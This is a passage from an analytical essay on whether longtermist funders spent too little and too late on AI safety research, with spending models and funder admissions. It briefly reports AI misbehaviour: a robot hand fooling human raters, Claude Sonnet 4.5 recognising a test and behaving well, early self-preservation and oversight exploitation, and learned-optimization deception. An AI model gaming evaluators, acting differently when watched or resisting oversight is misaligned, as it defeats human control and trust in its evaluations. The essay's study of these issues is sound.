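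Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, asked how much good Good Ventures would do with its "last dollar", one it saved now and gave away only when using up its fortune. He compared this with giving a dollar immediately to GiveWell's recommended charities, most of which work on global health. He could imagine four developments that would make the last dollar do five times as much good: Open Philanthropy might come to put much more weight on the distant future, it might do the same for animals, a cause such as AI might turn out to need billions, or something nobody had thought of might come along. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. A 34% chance of doing five times as much good is worth more than a certainty of doing the usual amount, so this rough calculation favored saving.

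AI was therefore one of his reasons for saving. He wrote that within several years transformative AI might look "more robustly imminent" and there might be ways to spend billions of dollars on reducing the risk, though he had not seen many so far.

The argument is a fair reason to save money for AI instead of spending it on global health. It is a weaker reason to have delayed AI grants in 2016, because it compares future grants with malaria nets, not with grants to alignment researchers at the time. The 5% ceiling didn't limit spending either. Five percent of Moskovitz's $8 billion was $400 million, but Open Philanthropy expected to finish investigating a little over $100 million of grants that year, and Karnofsky said that giving was still well short of the budget. Even the $200–300 million it gave in later years was under the limit. The plan to save 95% of the money can't explain why some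 of the remaining 5% went unspent, which is better explained by limited staff time and too few grants that Open Philanthropy thought good enough.

Karnofsky had other reasons for moving slowly. He didn't want to cut a cause's budget abruptly whenever his views changed, since grantees and other donors needed to be able to plan. He worried that other donors would avoid a cause if Good Ventures filled every funding gap in it. He also would have been uncomfortable making only unconventional bets, in case he was misguided in some fundamental way. But he was less hesitant to raise a cause's budget quickly than to cut it, so the wish for stability explains little of the caution on AI.

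He called his view of the last dollar tentative and unstable, and admitted that his organisation had not given the subject as much thought as it should have. In its next update, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was "still far from having a fully developed framework". A former GiveWell employee had already disagreed with the policy in *Should Good Ventures focus on current giving opportunities* in November 2016. He assigned values to various futures and found giving now about four times as good as giving later, even after excluding futures so rich that donations would hardly matter. He reasoned that the world would probably keep improving and need the money less. He called the exercise "a little silly". It also fits global health better than AI, where the need was likely to grow.

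### When early work is worth more

Toby Ord made the best-known argument about timing in his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The essay discusses people's work rather than donors' money, but much of the reasoning applies to money too.

Ord gave one major reason for delay, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that developers have built another kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

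Other work gains from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. Skills and political influence acquired early are useful for longer. Recruits can bring in further recruits. Ord suggested that an hour of movement-building could yield a hundred hours of labour later, and that work on growth or on choosing a direction might be worth ten times as much now as later. Finally, some research has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end won't speed it up much. Ord was least sure about this last point, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

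He advised spending the coming decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and choosing a direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would win academic respect, attract recruits or show whether the risk was real.

Ord's essay supports only part of the critics' case. He favoured field-building, which Open Philanthropy said was its priority, and his argument implies that it should have done more, since the AI Fellowship received about 5% of the main grants of 2015–2020. But on Ord's reasoning, a low budget for technical research in 2016 was largely correct, except where the research drew people into the field. He was relying on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. If he had expected it around 2030, a decade of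 preparation would have left very little time for the research.

### A two-period illustration

The following example uses invented numbers and does not model any real fund. A donor has a fund of size 1 and spends a share *x* of it now. The rest grows at a rate *r*, and the donor spends it in a second period. With probability *p*, transformative AI arrives before the second period, and only *x* counts. Otherwise, the total is *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 + *r*), or 1 + *r* − *rx*.

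Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the total spent does the same amount of good. The donor wants the largest value of

*p* ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 + *r* − *rx*).

At the best *x*, moving a little more money forward gains as much in the early case as it loses in the late one:

*p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)*r*/(1 + *r* − *rx*).

Rearranging gives *x* = *p*(1 + *r*)/*r*, capped at 1. With a 10% chance of early AI and money that doubles (*p* = 0.1, *r* = 1), he should spend 20% now. He should spend at least the share *p* however well his investments do, because having spent almost nothing when AI arrives is so bad. If his investments barely grow, he should spend everything now.

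Ord's considerations can be added to the model with one more term, *g*, the rate at which early work changes in value before the second period. Early work gains value if students go on to train other students, and loses value if the research goes out of date. If *g* is less than *r*, the best share to spend now becomes *p*(1 + *r*)/(*r* − *g*), still capped at 1. If early work grows in value at least as fast as the investments, the donor should spend the whole fund now.

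| Change from the basic case (*p* = 0.1, *r* = 1) | Best share to spend now |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Chance of early AI is 15% | 30% |
| Chance of early AI is 35% | 70% |
| Early work keeps a tenth of its value | 11% |
| Early work grows in value by half | 40% |
| Good grants exist for only 5% of the fund | 5% |

The last row represents the funders' usual defence. If good grants run out at 5%, the donor should make them and save the rest, and his low spending is no mistake. With these numbers, though, being limited to 5% when 20% would have been best does as much harm as losing about 6% of the fund at the start. He should be willing to pay up to that much to remove the limit, for instance by hiring grantmakers or persuading professors to start groups. If he can't remove it at any reasonable price, more money would have made no difference. Karnofsky later rejected the idea that a funder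 should "push on a string" and treat the amount spent as a target. He was right that bad grants don't become good because time is short, but a donor can spend money to create good ones.

Money that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, so the basic case roughly describes a donor in 2016 thinking about the years to 2030. Cook and Corlouer suppose that at least a sixth of Open Philanthropy's budget was for AI, and a sixth of Moskovitz's $8 billion is about $1.3 billion. Spending 20% of that over 14 years comes to $19 million a year, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy's main AI grants averaged from 2015 to 2020. A donor who put the chance of early AI at 35% would have spent about $67 million a year.

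The match with $19 million is partly luck, since it depends heavily on the assumed sixth and on counting the OpenAI and Georgetown grants. But because of it, critics can't easily show from the totals alone that the funders spent too little given their own beliefs. They have to argue that the funders should have put the chance of early AI above 10%, which Karnofsky had called a minimum, or that early work would have kept growing in value, so the amount claim depends partly on the belief claim.

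### Cook and Corlouer's model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a much fuller model on 24 October 2022. It assumes that a single funder controls all the effective altruism movement's money for AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The probability that AI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so early gains in preparedness add almost nothing, middle gains add a lot, and later gains add less and less. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall probability of success, given the user's guess about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

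In their simplest version, which includes only research, money *M* grows at rate *r* and falls with spending *x*, while research *R* accumulates at a rate of *x*^0.3 a year. The exponent gives research diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending raises that year's progress by only about 23%. Steep diminishing returns favour steady spending over a rush at the end, but under the S-shaped curve, a funder with little money and a hard problem may do best to save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

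Cook and Corlouer found these average rates for 2022–2030, as a percentage of the fund per year:

| Difficulty of the problem | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Their text gives slightly different numbers for the hard cases in different places. "Easy" means a 25% chance of success if AI had arrived that year, "medium" means 10% and "hard" means 4%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 1.6% to 39%. The gain was smallest when the problem was hard and AI was expected in the distant future, and largest when the difficulty was medium and AI was expected around 2030.

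The results depend on about 40 inputs. Cook guessed their values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model does not properly account for research the funder does not pay for, which the two men considered its biggest weakness. It also holds the returns to spending constant over time, although they thought real funders were short of people to vet grants and of large projects with high returns. One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% annual discount for other catastrophes was much too high, which would make the model favor early spending too strongly. The reader also found it suspicious that, in an alternative version, the funder's effort peaked after the year when AI was most likely to arrive.

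The biggest problem with the inputs emerged 18 days after publication. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as the movement's wealth, $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's. Cook estimated that the movement's capital had grown by 21% a year since 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's money, it had grown from $10 billion to $15.3 billion, or about 6% a year. In the model, slower growth lowers the best rate of spending, but that rate is still higher than the movement's actual rate. Halving the money cuts the model's measure of success by about 31%.

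On 29 November, after the collapse, Cook added a new analysis that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges and allowed the capital to shrink. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. Among plans that changed the rate once, the best spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results are less dramatic than the 35% in the table and easier to believe.

An earlier, simpler model produced lower spending rates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if AI was coming soon. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes the best strategy under the same model as investing everything while AI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then spending about 3% a year once the median date is within a few decades. Its author thought the model was wrong but possibly close enough to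 be useful.

These models concern the 2020s, so applying them to earlier years takes some care. Open Philanthropy's main AI grants from 2017 to 2019 averaged about 2.4% a year when measured against a sixth of Moskovitz's 2015 fortune, which is below Cook's 4–6% and close to the simpler model's 3%. The models therefore support a moderate version of the amount claim, that the funders should perhaps have spent up to two and a half times as much. They don't support the claim that every sensible calculation would have shown they should spend ten times as much.

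Cook's inputs also bear on what early donors should have bought. He guessed that a dollar spent on influence in 2022 went 60% as far as one spent in 2015, because more people were competing for developers' attention. That favours buying influence early. But he also guessed that influence fades by half every 2.8 years, so only about 17% of what a donor bought in 2015 would be left by 2022. He guessed that research loses only about 3% of its value a year, which would leave about 81% after seven years. If those guesses are anywhere near right, the early money should have leaned towards research, whereas about three-quarters of Open Philanthropy's went to OpenAI and Georgetown, largely to gain influence. Ord would have guessed that early research keeps much less of its value, and the dispute over what the early money should have bought depends a good deal on which of them is right.

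### How waiting turned out

Saving paid off very well from 2015 to 2021, when Moskovitz's fortune grew to 2.6 times its original size. Technology shares then fell, and by October 2022 Forbes put the fortune at $8.2 billion, almost exactly its 2015 value. Including the roughly $1.5 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away by then, the fortune had grown about 21% in seven years, slightly less than the rise in American consumer prices. It has since recovered.

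A donor who held money back in 2015 therefore did well by spending it in 2021, but would have gained nothing in real terms by waiting until the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Much of the money was in the shares of two technology companies, so donors should not have counted on a steady 5% annual return. Better knowledge, the other promised benefit of waiting, was more reliable, since by 2022 Open Philanthropy could fund experiments like Redwood's.

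The funders' best investment may have been in AI itself. Moskovitz and Tallinn were among the first investors in Anthropic in 2021, and Bankman-Fried put in $500 million about a year later. In the two-period example, the donor has unused savings if AI arrives early. Unlike ordinary savings, shares in an AI company should be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is when a donor worried about AI most needs money.

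Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he gives this as one of his reasons. But he says that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so the policy doesn't work well if very little time is left. Critics add that early money and the approval of well-known safety donors may have helped Anthropic get started and intensified the race. Tallinn replies that its founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere.

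Bankman-Fried's stake didn't fund any AI safety grants. FTX's administrators sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and put the money towards repaying creditors. Listed grants from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

A much larger sum may come from Anthropic's co-founders and staff. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. The following month investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Many of the early employees came from the same circles as the longtermist funders, so a large part of the money could go to AI safety. But a pledge to charity doesn't commit the donor to a particular cause.

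The cause may soon have far more money than it had in 2016, which is a reason for Good Ventures to have spent more early on. In the earlier illustration, if other donors bring twice the size of the original fund to the second period, the best share to spend now rises from 20% to 40%, because the late period will be well supplied without the donor's savings and the early one won't. In 2016 Anthropic did not exist and nobody could have predicted its staff's fortunes. But Karnofsky did expect that AI might come to look imminent within several years, and a donor who expects that can also expect other people to notice and start giving.

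## After ChatGPT: whether earlier money would have helped

When ChatGPT appeared, alignment research was clearly behind what developers needed. To fault the funders for this, critics also have to show that a better-funded field could have achieved more by then, and there is less evidence for that.

### How far behind alignment was

About 30 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2017, about 50 in 2020, and somewhere between 100 and 300 in 2022. These estimates come from different people with different ideas of who counts. The highest one for 2022 includes independent researchers and trainees, so the field grew less than sixfold in those two years. The counts also leave out academics who did relevant work but didn't call it AI safety, though the field would still be small after any reasonable correction. Of the 70 or so technical groups that had formed by 2025, only 16 existed at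 the end of 2020, and several of those consisted of one professor and a few students.

By 2025 there were about 600 technical AI safety researchers and another 500 people working on governance, policy and advocacy, so most of the growth came after GPT-3. Critics can take this as evidence that donors built the field too late, but it also fits the view that people joined because AI had become impressive, which no grant could have hurried. Coefficient Giving attributes a significant increase in the number of qualified researchers interested in safety to progress in AI.

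When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, its researchers' one practical way to make a language model do what people wanted was to train it on human feedback. They had tried this on GPT-2 the year before. The model learned to continue a passage in a chosen style, but when they asked for summaries it mostly copied sentences from the article. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020 without training it this way. InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback, became the default only in January 2022. By May 2020, researchers had also proposed ways to supervise a system whose work people can't easily check, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, but they had tried these mostly on toy problems.

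More grants to people outside OpenAI would have done little to shorten the 20 months between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The company owned the model and employed people who had developed the method, and Microsoft had promised it $1 billion in 2019.

ChatGPT used the same method. At its launch, OpenAI admitted that the chatbot sometimes made up plausible answers and sometimes obeyed harmful requests. GPT-3's creators had also written in 2020 that the model's decisions were not easy to interpret. Amodei, who led that work, has since written that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers do not know precisely why it chooses certain words over others or why it occasionally makes a mistake. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It said it had no solution yet, because training on human feedback only works if people can judge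 the results. These admissions are easier to believe because they reflected badly on products the companies were selling, although a company may also talk up an unsolved problem to attract researchers.

Alignment's supporters were also unprepared to persuade people. A reader started the discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* to ask why nobody had spent the previous decade training spokespeople, writing for the public and placing people in government. The reader thought this would probably have been much easier than training alignment researchers.

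Most of the replies don't suggest that money was the obstacle. One commenter pointed out that the community had been tiny and that people suited to outreach were already doing it: Rob Miles had been making videos about AI safety since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had been writing for Vox since 2018. Another had expected AI risk to become a mainstream concern, but not so suddenly, and would have wanted some ambitious policy demands ready if they had foreseen the speed. Someone who organised volunteers blamed a culture with far more thinkers than doers, in which the thinkers sometimes discouraged outreach. Others mentioned that GPT-3 had surprised most people during the pandemic, and that there had been many possible futures to prepare for. One rejected the premise because AI risk had become a semi-respectable concern and the British government was putting millions into safety.

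Dan Hendrycks, one of the AI Fellows chosen in 2020, did mention money. In 2022 he saw that a surge of interest was coming, and he gave up much of his technical work to write about the risks for experts and the public. But in 2023 his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, was short of funds and still trying to raise enough to hire a writer. This suggests that cheap and useful projects could go unfunded even after ChatGPT, though it isn't evidence about 2017.

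Alignment remains unsolved four years after ChatGPT. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models fully and towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

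The field has grown perhaps twentyfold since 2017 without solving the problem, so a somewhat larger field in 2017 would not have solved it by 2022 either. A larger field might still have made useful progress, and three lines of research from those years give some idea of how much.

### Learning from human feedback

The method behind ChatGPT owes most to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train a system to do things people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A separate neural network learns to predict these choices, and the robot learns by trial and error to do what that network predicts people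 will prefer. The person compares more clips as the robot improves. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach it the backflip.

The work also exposed a weakness. In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Because people rewarded what looked right to them, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

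Donors contributed a little to this research. Leike had held a six-month fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy had just made its grant to OpenAI. But OpenAI and DeepMind employed the authors and had their own reasons to want systems that do what people ask. The experiments were also cheap, and researchers at Berkeley published a related method for simulated cars the same year. More money for the method itself in 2017 would at best have brought it forward slightly.

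Money spent studying the method's weaknesses might have helped more. The robot hand was an early, harmless example of a system that satisfies the people judging it without doing what they want. A university group could have studied such failures in 2017 without a powerful model, and companies had less commercial reason to do so. If a dozen students had spent the years before ChatGPT on this, developers might have known more about when they could trust human ratings. This is the best candidate for a missed opportunity, although results from simulated robots might not have applied to language models.

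### MIRI's main bet

MIRI is an example of an unusual idea that donors did pay for. In 2017 it began a new research programme, most of which it kept private. It hoped to find a foundation for AI that didn't rely on the training methods behind deep learning and that would let people understand and direct the AI's reasoning. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI throughout.

That December Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the whole approach was mistaken.

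Whether extra money would have helped MIRI depends on why its research failed. More engineers might have helped if the plan was good but badly carried out, but if the approach was mistaken, more money would have led to the same failure, perhaps a little sooner. The failure lends some support to the doubts of Open Philanthropy's sceptical advisers, although they had judged MIRI's earlier work, not the work that failed.

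A donor who backed MIRI for its main programme would have been disappointed in that programme, but would also have helped pay for useful ideas and people. In 2019, researchers MIRI supported published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which describes how training might produce a system that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only until training ends. Researchers later tested versions of this idea on language models. The paper's lead author, Evan Hubinger, went on to work at Anthropic.

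### The first interpretability researchers

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. In 2017 very few people did it with safety in mind. The most influential was Chris Olah, one of Karnofsky's early advisers, who worked at Google. That year he and two colleagues published methods for generating images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, which gives a clue to what that part detects.

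By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI, where his small team studied an image-recognition network from 2014. They found, for example, a unit that detects cars by combining the outputs of units that detect windows and wheels. It responds most when the windows are above the wheels. The network was public, so outsiders could have done this work too, but they had no one to teach them how.

A little extra money for interpretability research could have achieved a lot. The research needed little computing power, and Olah could have trained more people if someone had paid for apprentices and he had been willing to take them. By 2025 interpretability was one of the largest branches of technical safety research. But Open Philanthropy's main programme for training researchers, the AI Fellowship, was for doctoral students and would have excluded a young Olah. A donor who wanted more people like him would have needed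 another way to find them.

### Why early recruitment compounds

The best argument for spending more in 2017 is that researchers take years to train and can then train others. Suppose a donor pays for 20 extra doctoral students that year at the AI Fellowship's price of about $235,000 each, or $4.7 million in total. Suppose also that half of them are working on alignment after four years, and that each researcher then brings one more into the field every three years. Their number would grow by about 26% a year, which is close to estimates of the field's actual growth.

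Another donor invests the same $4.7 million at 5% a year and spends it in 2021. By then it has grown enough to pay for 24 students, half of whom join the field in 2025.

| Year | Extra researchers if the donor pays in 2017 | Extra researchers if the donor waits until 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 0 |
| 2022 | 13 | 0 |
| 2025 | 25 | 12 |
| 2027 | 40 | 19 |

The patient donor's investments would have to grow about 2.5-fold in four years to catch up. In the earlier two-period example, such a donor should spend everything immediately.

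The lead depends on how readily researchers bring in others. If each recruits someone only every seven years, the early donor is ahead by just 18 to 15 in 2027. The recruits also have to be people who would not have come anyway. Earlier recruits were still valuable after ChatGPT, when many people wanted to join the field, because newcomers need mentors. Coefficient Giving describes finding mentors as a frequent roadblock for people entering the field, and a researcher who started in 2017 could have been a mentor by 2022.

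In this example, the money would have achieved less by the two dates critics care most about. None of the students would have finished by the time GPT-3 appeared, though some might have published useful work. By 2022 there would have been 13 more researchers in a field of 100 to 300. To add 100 by then, the donor would have had to pay for about 160 students in 2017, which would have cost $37 million, only a little more than the OpenAI grant. But the AI Fellowship drew just over 180 applicants for its first class, so the donor would have had to accept nearly all of them or find many more.

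### How much money the early field could use

The field had about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017, so it could not have absorbed a very large sum quickly. At what companies were spending per researcher, an extra $10 million a year would have paid for about 33 more. It could instead have supported more than 200 doctoral students, or seven for every existing researcher. Some of the money would probably have gone to higher pay for people already in the field, or to moving them between employers.

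The grants that Open Philanthropy considered give a more realistic estimate. In 2017 it could have given MIRI another $1 million a year and Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre another $0.4 million to $0.9 million, which would have covered the rest of what Russell thought the centre could spend at first. By 2020 the centre might have used almost $6 million a year beyond its grant, if Russell's forecast was right. Ten more places in each of the Fellowship's first three classes would have cost about $1.4 million a year by then. Together these come to a little under $2 million in 2017 and about $7 million in 2020.

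That would have raised Open Philanthropy's main technical grants by more than half in 2017 and perhaps doubled them by 2020. The increase is meaningful but far smaller than the tenfold one the donors' wealth would have allowed. The estimate leaves out groups that never formed because nobody offered to fund them. It also assumes that every recipient could have found good people. Few of the unfunded proposals of 2015 were very strong, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

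Good researchers mattered because research output is uneven. Over six months in 2022, roughly 80 people posted once on the Alignment Forum, 16 posted twice and six posted three times. Posts are a poor measure of quality, but this pattern is common in research. A larger field should contain more exceptional researchers if newcomers are as able as the people already there, but a donor who expands the field quickly can't count on that.

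New groups also needed leaders, and Open Philanthropy needed staff to find and assess them. It was still describing a shortage of such staff in 2024. Because of these constraints, earlier money could not have done much right away. But they are a weaker reason for not starting, because giving more people a chance to lead something small in 2017 was how to have more leaders by 2022.

### Research that needed stronger models

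More researchers would have achieved little if the important experiments were still impossible. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from his field. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, the model appeared to behave perfectly, but it had recognised that it was in a test. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about tests with its activity on prompts about real users. They could then subtract the difference to make the model treat a test as real, which gave a more accurate result. Nanda says nobody could study this properly even a year earlier, because models were not capable enough.

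He thinks the field's older goal of understanding networks almost completely is basically useless. His team at Google DeepMind has given it up, as he, Lewis Smith and their colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. If he is right, paying for 20 more interpretability researchers in 2017 would mostly have funded research that led nowhere.

Besides better models, Nanda's team had needed a better way to tell whether its research was useful. It spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. For the first half of the year, the team measured how faithfully the technique could reconstruct that activity, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much. Then it began testing the technique on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations when researchers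 didn't know what was going on, but worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team had capable models throughout, so the improvement came from testing usefulness, which a donor could have asked for in 2017.

People who learn on weak models can also move to stronger ones, as Nanda's team did, and as Olah did when he went from image recognition to language models. Outsiders could study GPT-2 from 2019, well before ChatGPT. Coefficient Giving is probably right that there are many more concrete opportunities now than in the recent past, partly because researchers have better AI tools. But it wrote that while appealing for new donors, and the argument also excuses its own earlier restraint. The shortage of capable models is a better reason for having funded few experiments before 2020 than for having trained few people.

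### Safety work that made better products

More money could also have done harm. Training on human feedback, a technique from safety research, made language models less likely to produce harmful answers and much easier to use. In OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, over a hundred times as many. Ten months later, the technique helped make ChatGPT a success, and rivals hurried to catch up.

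Christiano defended the research in early 2023. He argued that companies would have found other ways to make their models useful, such as training them on human-written answers. He thought holding the method back might have slowed progress for a while, but expected a more sudden jump once people realised what the models could do. He also thought researchers had to get simple methods working before they could study where those methods fail, and he judged the research's overall effect positive. He was assessing his own work, and nobody can say how long companies would have taken to make their models useful without it.

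His defence also weakens the case for having spent more. If companies would soon have developed the method anyway, the researchers did little harm by developing it early, but donors had little need to pay for it. Sceptics argue that companies would also develop interpretability anyway, since customers don't want to rely on a product that nobody understands. Extra donations do most good where companies have little reason to spend, such as theory, independent tests of dangerous behaviour, and training people.

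Those choices also carry risks. MIRI's programme was about as far from a commercial product as AI research could be, and it failed. Training people is more promising, but many who train in safety go on to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where they may make the models safer, more capable or both. If several of the 13 extra researchers in the example had sped up AI, the donor might have done better to fund fewer students and choose them more carefully.

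## 2024–2025: What the funders have admitted

In March 2025, Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive since July 2023, made the clearest admission so far by any longtermist funder that it had spent too little on AI safety. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. He called that rate "too slow" and thought the organisation should have expanded this work earlier and more aggressively.

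About half of the money went to benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. Some of these helped governments and companies measure whether a model could assist with a cyberattack or the creation of a pandemic. A benchmark can show that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't make the model safer. Research on how to do that was funded from the other $25 million or so.

### Berger's reasons

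Berger blamed the slow spending partly on difficulty hiring senior people. Cotra, who managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI's capabilities. Open Philanthropy looked outside for a senior replacement with long experience in technical safety work but found none, so Peter Favaloro took over late that year.

The other reason was disappointment with what past technical grants had achieved. Berger thought his organisation had relied on that experience for too long as progress in AI changed what such grants could do. By 2024 language models were showing some early signs of behaviour that researchers had long predicted, such as trying to preserve themselves or exploiting the limits of human oversight. Researchers could test a prediction on a real model and see whether a remedy worked. Earlier grants were made when this was impossible, so their results were a poor guide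 to what new ones would achieve.

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving described the mistake slightly differently. It said it had been slow to act on the view that returns were rising, which implies that at least some of its staff already held that view. The hiring trouble also suggests that Open Philanthropy's problem was at least partly a failure to act on a change it had noticed, which calls for more staff or more nerve rather than better analysis.

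In the same essay, Open Philanthropy welcomed the independent bets of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which had paid for some technical research before Open Philanthropy expanded. It argued that because it supplied so much of the field's money, other donors could help correct its blind spots. It also told prospective donors that it could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Admitting past mistakes suits such an appeal, but Berger had made the same admission seven months earlier in an ordinary annual review.

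Berger also admitted that Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire someone for information security, which includes preventing the theft of a trained model's parameters. It had recognised early on that this work was important, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it. He did not cite disappointing returns as a reason for the delay.

### How far back "earlier" reaches

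Berger didn't say when the expansion should have begun, but the rest of his review makes it hard to read "earlier" as covering 2016–2019. His main regret is that the organisation misjudged how better models had changed the value of research, and models good enough for the experiments he describes did not exist before 2020. He also calls Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and the field-building that accompanied it "very prescient in hindsight". The fund that Coefficient Giving was glad to have had alongside it began only in 2023.

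A year earlier, in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) admitted in detail that his organisation had been slow to respond to lead poisoning. It had considered the cause since 2019 and commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start working on the problem in earnest. He listed the chances it had missed and concluded that its need for confidence had led it to wait too long. He has published no such history for technical AI safety, so the fairest reading is that he regrets the pace of roughly 2022 to 2024, and perhaps of the years since GPT-3.

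Open Philanthropy's technical spending seems to have kept pace with the field. The main technical grants of 2019 provided a little over $4 million outside OpenAI, compared with $50 million in 2024. The field had about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020 and about 600 by 2025, so both sums come to roughly $80,000 per researcher. The comparison is crude because it sets money committed in one year against money spread over several, but it weakens the argument that if $50 million was too little in 2024, the 2019 grants must have been far too little. A funder that wanted the field to grow faster would still have had to increase its spending before the field grew.

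In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that a lack of talent and of "strategic clarity" held the organisation back at first, so it mostly funded research centres and ways of bringing people into the field. As an example of how well early bets can turn out, he describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 for a summer programme that some Stanford students were running as a side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time, more than once a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

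Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS, and some of its alumni would have entered the field anyway. Even so, the example supports his critics' case as much as his own. The grant cost about as much as supporting one doctoral student through the AI Fellowship. If the obstacle was a lack of talent, funders could have addressed it cheaply in 2017 by paying for several such programmes, though someone would have had to offer to run them, as the students did in 2019.

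### Too few grantmakers

In his 2024 review, Berger had already admitted that Open Philanthropy hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. Its grantmaking in these areas grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each managed at least three times as much money as before. They were too few to take up the opportunities that followed ChatGPT. He added that there were few experienced people to hire because other funders had long neglected these risks.

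Open Philanthropy had also paused new commitments in this area until early 2023. It then planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it found enough grants that met a higher standard than before. When a reader complained that this was far too cautious for AI, an employee replied that the main obstacle was a lack of staff, and that the organisation still wasn't finding as many qualified candidates as it wanted.

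The shortage was especially bad in technical research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2026, Cotra recalled that everyone who had worked on the technical grants had left by the time she took them over in late 2023, some of them for Bankman-Fried's foundation. She described the portfolio as "somewhat orphaned". She had made no grants in her first six years or so at Open Philanthropy. After FTX collapsed, she made 50 in about six weeks to people the collapse had affected. Evidently, a newcomer to grantmaking could approve more than one grant per working day in an emergency, when nobody expected her to study each proposal closely.

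Cotra wanted to change her approach so that she could explain how a line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, and answer people who doubted it. She renewed existing grants fairly quickly but put most of her effort into the benchmarks, for which she issued an unusually narrow and detailed call for proposals. She was pleased with the results but admitted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less work on each.

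Her account also helps explain Berger's "difficulty" with hiring. Karnofsky, who had been her manager, left around the time she took over, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI. She found it hard to recruit people for an approach she hadn't fully worked out, and as a perfectionist she struggled to delegate. She suspects she might have got through the benchmark grants faster alone. So the slowness of 2024 came partly from a deliberate choice to study fewer grants more closely and partly from ordinary management problems that a larger budget would not have solved.

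### What other insiders regret

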